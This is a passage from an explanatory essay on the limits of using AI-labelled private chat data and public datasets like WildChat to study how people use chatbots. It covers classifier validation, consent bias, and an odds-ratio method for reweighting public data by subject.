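Aggregate analysis also requires outsiders to trust the company's classifiers. Claude both took part in the conversations and labeled them, so a failing that Claude doesn't recognize could be missing from the results. Researchers can't read the conversations to check. Shao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study.

They tested their questions on WildChat instead. For each question, they compared Claude's answers with their own on 10 conversations, found 56% agreement at first, and rewrote the instructions until the answers matched completely. This shows only that the final instructions worked on those 10 conversations. Even on 10 new ones, a classifier that was right 75% of the time would get a perfect score about 6% of the time. Anthropic says some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations,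 because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. It also removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected a fault in the wording.

Anthropic can check some labels against records that outsiders don't have. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, compared its labels with automatic logs. The logs recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code. A label for whether a user felt comforted can't be checked this way because no log records it.

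Publishing the aggregate results lets others recheck the calculations, such as the 37% figure, but not the labels behind them. A better check would be to ask a random sample of users whether independent researchers could read one of their conversations and compare it with Claude's labels. Some would refuse, which would bring consent bias into the estimated error rate, but the main results would still cover everyone.

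### Checking public datasets against private totals

Totals from private chats can also help reveal problems with public data. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared the results with Claude.ai. Coding was common in all three, at 15% to 25% of conversations. But WildChat contained many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models could or would do. The datasets come from different products and dates, so these differences don't measure consent bias by themselves.

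A company could measure it directly by asking the same questions about all its users and about only those who allow training. Suppose that 10% of all conversations are emotional but only 8% of the consented ones are. The odds calculation from the sensitivity analysis then gives the ratio of the two sharing rates:

(0.08 / 0.92) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.78

Emotional conversations would then be 78% as likely as others to enter the consented data. The company could publish this ratio for every common subject without releasing any chats, and researchers could use the ratios instead of guesses in a sensitivity analysis. OpenAI's test of WildChat as a substitute for production traffic couldn't measure these ratios, because both of its samples came from people who had consented.

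Published totals would also let researchers weight a public dataset by subject. If health made up 3% of the public chats and 6% of all chats with the same product, each public health chat would count about twice as much, but all of them would still come from people willing to share one.
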